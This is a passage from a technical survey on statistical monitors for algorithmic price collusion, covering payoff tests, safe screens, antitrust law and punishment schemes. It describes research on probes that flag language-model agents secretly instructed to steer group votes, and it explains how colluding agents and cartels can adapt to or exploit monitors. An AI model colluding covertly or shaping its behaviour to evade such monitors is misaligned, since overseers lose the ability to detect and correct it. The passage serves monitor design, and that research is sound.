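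On simulated data, this version also moved colluding programs towards more competitive prices and found no better strategy in the control case. Profits, however, seemed to rise, with considerable noise, when programs were given only their own prices, and did not rise significantly when they were given each other's. Courthoud suspects that the new strategy fits chance patterns in the data. This is likely because the programs explore little late in training, so many of the "most recent" observations may date from a time when the rival behaved differently.

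### Control groups for measuring false alarms

Courthoud's single control case raises the wider question of which innocent behaviour a researcher should use to test a monitor. Mohsin and Rahman (2026) show how much this choice matters in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* They study groups of three to eight language-model agents that discuss a case for four rounds and then vote. In some groups, one or more agents have private instructions to steer the vote towards an option that the evidence does not support. The monitors use the agents' internal activations, which are the numbers a model computes while it writes.

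Earlier evaluations compared agents given collusive instructions to ordinary honest agents. Mohsin and Rahman added several groups that only resemble colluders. Some agents received the collusive instructions but refused them. Others coordinated through a private channel for an honest purpose, openly stated a preference for the target option, or faced public pressure over costs.

One published type of detector, which they rebuilt, flagged the following shares of agents:

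| Agents | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Colluders | 88% |
| Agents who refused the same instructions | 85% |
| Honest agents coordinating in private | 76% |
| Ordinary honest agents | 19% |

The detector responded mainly to the presence of an instruction. Its false alarm rate also depends on which agents it monitors. If half of the honest agents coordinate in private, the rate is about 48% rather than 19%.

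Pooling the control groups can conceal the same problem. Mohsin and Rahman set the threshold of their best monitor so that it flagged 1% of all 1,900 innocent episodes, or 19. It flagged 5% of the 300 episodes with refusers, so about 15 of the 19 false alarms came from that group. Researchers should therefore report the false alarm rate for each control group.

They found another flaw in how researchers score monitors. A rule that only checked whether anyone had voted for the target option identified successful collusion almost perfectly after the vote but detected nothing before it. A test of a price monitor has the same flaw if it uses only simulations that ended in high prices and lets the monitor see those prices.

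In repeated games, the closest equivalent of a refuser is a patient program that remembers past play and could punish its rival, but prices competitively. A screen based only on a program's design would flag it. Honest coordinators correspond to hotels that all respond to the same weekday demand. The control groups should also include learners that are still exploring, sellers hit by a common cost shock, and badly trained programs.

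These controls are still needed because Ville's inequality bounds the chance of a false alarm only when the null hypothesis holds, and innocent sellers can violate that hypothesis, for example by continuing to explore as they learn.

### Legal weight

Even a correct finding of tacit collusion usually does not establish an offence. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade, and Hartline and colleagues note that liability for collusion requires overt communication. Since the Supreme Court's 2007 decision in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly*, courts dismiss a complaint at the outset if it describes only parallel conduct and nothing that suggests an agreement.

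In 2024, the US Department of Justice sued RealPage, which sells rent-setting software to landlords. The government alleged that landlords used the software to share confidential information and align their rents. The case rested on that information sharing, and high rents alone would not have been enough.

European Union law is somewhat broader. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers agreements and "concerted practices", a looser form of coordination that still requires some direct or indirect contact between competitors. Firms may still adapt to what they see their rivals do. In the *Wood Pulp* judgment of 1993, the Court of Justice held that parallel prices prove a concerted practice only if no other explanation is plausible. The court annulled most of the findings in that case after its experts attributed the parallel prices to the structure of the market.

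An alarm by itself cannot meet that standard, because any of the explanations in the table above could still be true. But it can justify a request for programs, logs and messages. With copies of the programs, an authority could run the forced-cut and retraining tests without disturbing the market. If the sellers use the same software supplier, the investigator can look there for the contact that the law requires.

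In US courts, an alarm could also support a "plus factor", a circumstance that makes an agreement more likely than independent conduct. One plus factor is that a firm acted against its own interest, which is close to what the payoff test measures. Courts give this factor less weight in markets with few sellers, because firms that merely anticipate each other's reactions also give up short-run profit. Since January 2026, a complaint under California's antitrust law need not allege facts that tend to exclude independent action, though it must still plausibly allege an agreement.

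A court also needs to know how the false alarm rate affects the probability that a flagged market is collusive. Suppose sellers collude in 20 of 1,000 markets and the monitor catches them all. With a false alarm rate of 5%, it may also flag 49 of the 980 competitive markets, so 29% of its alarms would be correct. With a rate of 0.1%, about 95% would be correct. In the pricing game, lowering the rate to 0.1% raises the threshold from 80 to 4,000. With a stake of 0.4, this delays the alarm from round 30 to round 56.

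Legislators could give the statistical finding more weight by adopting the per se rule that Hartline and colleagues propose, under which failing the audit would itself be the violation. The authority would no longer have to prove an agreement or a punishment scheme, but who broke the law would depend on the tolerance and the range of plausible costs.

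## When the agents respond to the test

Once an alarm leads to a fine, the sellers play a different game, in which each price affects both their profit and their chance of being fined. A learning agent doesn't need to read about the test, as a manager might, because fines lower its payoffs and it adjusts to them as it would to any other loss.

Suppose the monitor in the pricing game stakes λ = 0.4, fines each flagged seller an amount *F* and then restarts with a wealth of 1. Two sellers that always post High pay the fine every 30 rounds, so each earns an average of 0.6 − *F*/30 per round. A fine above 9 leaves them worse off than if both posted Low. But if the monitor allows a tolerance, sellers can also avoid the fine by colluding mildly, and agents that learn from profits net of fines may well settle on doing so.

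### What the guarantees still cover

The false alarm guarantee holds even if the players know about the test. The condition for learning agents is that, given the past, no deviation gains on average in the next round, and that past can include the monitor's wealth and threshold. A seller that meets this condition keeps its protection even if its rivals know the test and want it fined. Sticking to its usual price is not enough to protect a seller, because a rival may be able to get it flagged by raising the rival's own price, as in the three-price game.

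The detection times are less robust. Gauthier and colleagues assume in their bounds that a player deviates in the same way throughout, but a player that knows the test has no reason to do so. The limit on how much regret a player can accumulate before an alarm still applies, because it holds for any behaviour. But detection rates measured on records from before the sellers knew of the test may be too optimistic.

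### How a screen can help a cartel

A badly chosen test can even make collusion easier. *Screening Adaptive Cartels* (Ortner, Chassang and colleagues, 2022) shows this for a screen that looks for structural breaks, as in the studies of pasta and sodium chlorate. In the paper's example, firms with no costs bid for a contract in every round, the lowest bid wins, and the buyer pays at most 1. At a set date, the regulator examines the winning bids and fines every firm if the price has jumped to a new level.

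Two firms with a discount factor of δ = 0.4 are too impatient to collude without the regulator. Sharing the contracts at a price of 1 is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.4) ≈ 0.83 to each, but a firm that bids just below 1 immediately wins a whole contract worth almost 1. With the regulator, the firms can agree to bid 1, and to bid 0 forever if anyone undercuts. Undercutting then causes a price collapse that makes both firms fail the test, and the regulator's fine is a punishment they could not impose themselves. With a small adjustment in the last round before the test, this agreement is an equilibrium whenever the fine, discounted to the time of undercutting, exceeds 0.5.

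Cyrenne and Harrington had found the same effect in earlier models, in which large and rapid price changes could trigger an investigation.

### Safe tests

Ortner and colleagues propose that regulators use tests that a firm can pass by its own conduct. They call a firm competitive if each of its bids is a stage-game best response to what the other firms are doing. A test is asymptotically safe if a competitive firm's chance of failing shrinks to zero as the record grows. This must hold for every cost structure the regulator considers possible and for any behaviour by the other firms, even if they are all in a cartel.

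They prove that such tests create essentially no new collusive equilibria. Firms stay in a cartel because they fear being punished for leaving. Let *G* be the largest chance that a competitive firm fails the test. A firm that leaves the cartel and plays a best response throughout the monitored period earns at least zero before any fine, since it can always decline to bid. It pays the fine with probability at most *G*, so the test makes the worst available punishment harsher by at most *G* times the fine. As that product shrinks to zero, any agreement the firms can sustain under the test comes arbitrarily close to one they could have sustained without it. The test also costs a competitive firm at most *G* times the fine.

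The structural-break screen does not meet this condition because a firm cannot pass it alone. If the others start a price war, the price drops no matter what that firm does.

The payoff test nearly meets the condition because it judges each player separately. With a fixed threshold, its false alarm rate stays at α instead of shrinking, but the monitor can raise the threshold as the record grows. In the pricing game with λ = 0.4, collusion increases wealth by 16% a round. If the threshold starts at 80 and rises by 5% a round, the chance of a false alarm at a late test date is close to zero, and wealth still crosses the threshold in round 44 when sellers always post High.

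Learning agents cannot be sure of playing a best response, since they don't know what the others will do. Ortner and colleagues point out that a weaker condition rules out new collusive equilibria. Each firm must have some way of passing the test, almost surely and without losing money, whatever the others do. A program with a regret guarantee gives a seller roughly such a way to pass, because the guarantee holds against any opponents. This is another reason to prefer low calibrated regret as the null hypothesis, with a tolerance that covers the program's guarantee.

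A monitor that counts evidence from the first round onwards poses a further problem. A seller that colluded for a while and then stopped may have left the monitor's wealth at 40 when the threshold for an alarm is 80. Even if the seller plays a best response from then on, the chance of an alarm can be as high as 50%, so the seller can no longer be sure of passing. In the later version of their paper, Ortner, Chassang and Kawai (2025) note that their result extends to tests that use the whole record, provided they give recent rounds enough weight that a firm competing in those rounds passes.

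The table gives the 2022 paper's assessment of several known screens. Some of these judgements are tentative.

| What the screen looks for | Can a competitive firm fail? | Can a cartel use it as a threat? |
|---|---|---|
| Structural breaks in prices | Yes, if the others start a price war | Yes |
| Firms whose bids respond differently to their characteristics | Yes, because bidding against a cartel differs from bidding within one | Yes |
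| Firms that win less often when they already have a lot of work | Yes, if a cartel's bids depend on who has work | Yes |
| Losing bids that do not follow costs | Yes, if a cartel's bids matter more to it than its costs | No, because any firm can let its bids rise with its costs |
| Too many near-ties | No, if preparing a bid is costly enough | No |
| Winners that could have bid more and still won | No | No |

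A regulator can still use an unsafe screen to decide what to investigate. If it fines only firms that also fail a safe test, the combined procedure is safe.

Ortner and colleagues argue that a failed safe test is the kind of evidence US courts have required since *Twombly*, because competitive behaviour cannot explain the failure. But a badly trained program could still fail one without colluding.

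### When a safe test reduces collusion

In equilibrium, a safe test should rarely raise an alarm. A cartel member can always get a payoff of about zero by competing, so it will not accept an expected fine larger than the most it could earn. If the fine is 20 times that maximum, the firm's chance of failing the test is at most 5% plus the false alarm rate. Cartels that survive have adapted to the test, so the absence of alarms is weak evidence that a market is competitive.

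Adapting can be expensive, though. Ortner and colleagues show this for a test that counts how often a rival matches a firm's bid or narrowly beats it. Preparing a bid costs money, so a competitive firm bids only if it would make a reasonable profit on the contract. If it often lost narrowly, it could win many more contracts by bidding slightly less. Suppose a bid costs at least 2% of the maximum price to prepare, and a loss counts as narrow if the gap is under 0.1%. A competitive firm then expects a tie or narrow loss in at most 0.1/2 = 5% of auctions. If the regulator fails firms whose share exceeds 25%, a competitive firm has at most a 0.25% chance of failing over 300 auctions.

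Now take two firms with no other costs, in a market where the buyer cancels any auction with only one bidder. Their most profitable scheme is for both to bid 1 every time, which fails the test. To pass, they have to accept lower prices in some rounds, and this can make the whole scheme collapse. For neither firm to want to undercut, the winning bid *b* must satisfy

$$b\;\le\;\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\,W,$$

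where *W* is the joint profit per round that the firms expect afterwards. With bids that cost 0.02 each, *W* is at most 0.96, and a price of 1 is just sustainable if δ is 0.51. Suppose the test reduces *W* to 0.95. The firms then cannot sustain a price above 0.99 in the round before, which reduces what they can expect in the round before that. The shortfall grows by about 2% with each step back, and after about 225 steps there is practically no profit left.

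Ortner and colleagues prove this unravelling only for discount factors just above the minimum for collusion. Firms that reprice daily are far more patient, and in this example they could accept a slightly lower price without any of them wanting to undercut it. The test's safety is therefore better established than its power to deter collusion.

There is some evidence that cartels adapt. Ortner and colleagues examined about 400 public-works auctions held in the Japanese city of Tsuchiura from 2007 to 2009, where earlier work had found signs of collusion. Almost no losing bids were very close to the winning one, and few winning bids were close to the maximum price. Authorities commonly treat closely spaced bids as suspicious, so the firms may have been avoiding that screen. That would explain the gap just above the winning bid, which the procurement test described earlier detects. The evidence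 is only suggestive, because the same gap could arise if a mediator coordinated the cartel's bids.

### Players who test each other

In the scheme of Capitaine and colleagues, the players themselves monitor and punish one another. They see each other's actions but not the probabilities behind them, so a single action rarely proves a deviation and they have to rely on statistics. Capitaine and colleagues compare this with anti-doping rules under which athletes face sanctions when their blood values over time become too unlikely for a clean athlete.

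The same method can support a cartel. Suppose the two sellers in the pricing game agree to post High with probability 0.9 and Low with probability 0.1. Each earns 0.579 a round on average, almost twice the competitive payoff. A seller who always posted Low would average 0.93 a round until the other noticed.

To test a player, the others keep a wealth process that needs no prior guess about the deviation. If the player has chosen action *a* in *N*(*a*) of the *n* rounds so far, they estimate its probability as

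$$\hat w(a)=\frac{N(a)+1}{n+K},$$

where *K* is the number of actions. When the player next chooses *a*, they multiply the wealth by this estimate divided by the agreed probability. The estimate uses only earlier rounds, so the bet is fair, and the resulting wealth equals that of the earlier test that spreads its money evenly over all possible mixes of actions.

If a seller posts Low from the start, the estimates of the probability of Low in the first three rounds are 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4, while the agreed probability is 0.1. Wealth therefore rises to 5, 33 and 250. It passes the usual two-player threshold of 40 in round 3, which triggers the alarm, and both sellers then post Low forever. If the seller instead posts Low in a fifth of rounds, the alarm takes about 140 rounds.

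Capitaine and colleagues derive a folk theorem from this scheme. Let *v* be a player's agreed payoff, *u* its payoff in the punishment phase, $\bar u$ the highest payoff in the game and γ the false alarm rate. Let τ be the longest average detection time for any fixed strategy that differs from the agreed one by at least ε. If

$$\delta^{\tau}\;\ge\;\frac{\bar u-(1-\gamma)v}{\bar u-u},$$

then each player earns at least (1 − γ)*v*, and no switch to another fixed strategy gains it more than ε + γ a round on average. Any feasible payoffs at least as high as those in the punishment phase can therefore be approximated if the players are patient enough.

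For the two sellers, the right-hand side is 0.64. With a detection time of 140 rounds, δ must be at least 0.997, compared with 0.60 if each could see the other's probabilities directly. A firm that reprices daily is patient enough to meet this threshold. The guarantee is loose, however, because with ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.05 it allows a seller to gain up to 0.15 a round by deviating, more than half of what the cartel adds to the seller's payoff. A tighter guarantee needs a smaller ε, and the paper's general bound on detection time grows like 1/ε⁵.

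### Two kinds of protection

This version of the test limits false punishment over the whole game, but the theorem covers only deviations to one fixed strategy. No test is powerful against every pattern of behaviour, and this one, like the payoff test, reacts slowly after a long period of compliance. A seller that has kept exactly to the agreement for 1,000 rounds and then always posts Low triggers the alarm after about 44 rounds instead of three. For the same reason, following the scheme is not worthwhile after some histories of play, so it is a Nash equilibrium but not subgame perfect.

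In the batch version, the players compare action frequencies with the agreed probabilities every *L* rounds. They punish for ever if the total difference reaches a limit *d*, and otherwise start afresh. A player that passes has chosen its actions about as often as agreed, so it cannot have gained much, whatever the order of its actions. Capitaine and colleagues prove that its gain is at most

$$d+3\,(1-\delta^{L})$$

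a round. The second term arises because a player can take its most profitable actions early in the batch, when they are worth slightly more. Because each batch starts afresh, the scheme is also approximately subgame perfect after all but a small share of histories. The price is the one noted earlier: in an endless game, a false punishment is certain to come eventually.

For two players with two actions each, the paper's formula requires batches of about 1.1 million rounds to bring the remaining gain from deviating down to 0.1. A batch would last 13 days for sellers that reprice every second and about 3,000 years for sellers that reprice daily. With batches this long, the faster sellers would wait at least 13 million years on average for a false punishment. A false punishment is certain eventually, but this matters less than the length of the batches, which limits the scheme to very fast markets.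 The players can use shorter batches if they accept a weaker guarantee.

### Price wars without a culprit

Economists had studied punishment based on noisy evidence long before this. In *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, Green and Porter (1984) consider firms that choose how much to produce and cannot see each other's output. They see only the market price, which also depends on random changes in demand. The firms restrict output until the price falls below an agreed trigger, then produce at the competitive level for a fixed period before restricting output again.

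The trigger price works as a test with a single observation. A firm that produces more than its share earns more today but makes a price war more likely. The scheme is an equilibrium if the extra profit from producing slightly more exactly offsets the expected loss from the added risk. Every firm then keeps to its share and knows that the others do too. When the price falls below the trigger, they all know that weak demand is the cause, but they start the price war anyway. If they didn't, nothing would deter overproduction the next time. Carrying out the threat is also rational for each firm, because competitive output is a best response when the others produce competitively.

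Green and Porter give an example with weekly prices, a 2.5% chance of a price war after each collusive week, and wars that last ten weeks. Each spell of collusion lasts 40 weeks on average, so the firms collude four-fifths of the time. If a collusive week is worth 0.6 and a competitive one 0.3, they average 0.54 a week. If the punishment were permanent, collusion would end for good after 40 weeks on average. Firms can tolerate frequent false alarms when punishments are short, but the permanent punishment in Capitaine and colleagues' scheme requires false alarms to be very rare.

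The example's figures are close to Porter's estimates for American rail freight in the 1880s, where a cartel operated openly. Green and Porter admit that their assumptions are restrictive, and they think it natural to suppose that the firms agreed on the scheme explicitly because it needs so much coordination. Learning agents may not need an agreement. *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025) describes earlier work in which Q-learning programs that could not monitor each other perfectly learned strategies remarkably similar to Green and Porter's.

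### Traces for an outside monitor

In Green and Porter's model, recurring price wars help hold a cartel together, though some policymakers took them as a sign that it was breaking down and concluded that they did not need to intervene. The wars also make the cartel easier to detect. If threats worked perfectly, firms would never carry them out, and an outsider would see only steady high prices. When firms have only noisy evidence of each other's behavior, the market keeps switching between high prices and price wars, and with a long enough price record an outsider can estimate both the trigger price and the length of the wars. The sign of collusion is a sharp fall in price that lasts for a similar time on each occasion and then reverses, without a matching change in costs or demand.

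The timing of price wars depends on what the firms can observe. In Green and Porter's model, wars follow unexpectedly low prices. In Rotemberg and Saloner's 1986 model, firms observe demand directly, and wars occur in booms, when undercutting is most tempting. A monitor that looks for wars only after weak demand would miss the ones that occur in booms.

A punishment scheme also needs partners that follow compatible rules, and an investigator with copies of the programs can check for this by pairing each with a program it did not train with. According to *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026), when Calvano and colleagues did this with their 2020 programs and let them keep learning, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20% before partly recovering. Eschenbaum and colleagues switched learning off and found that the new pairs returned to competitive play on average. They attribute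 this to the programs having fitted their original opponents too closely. A fall in prices after re-pairing therefore shows that the high prices depended on the particular pair, but it does not show that threats sustained them.

A monitor running the payoff test can detect a cartel of this kind without identifying its price wars. During a price war, the firms play the stage-game equilibrium, so those weeks add no evidence of collusion. In the pricing game with λ = 0.4 and no tolerance, the alarm still comes in the 30th collusive week, however many weeks of price war come before it.
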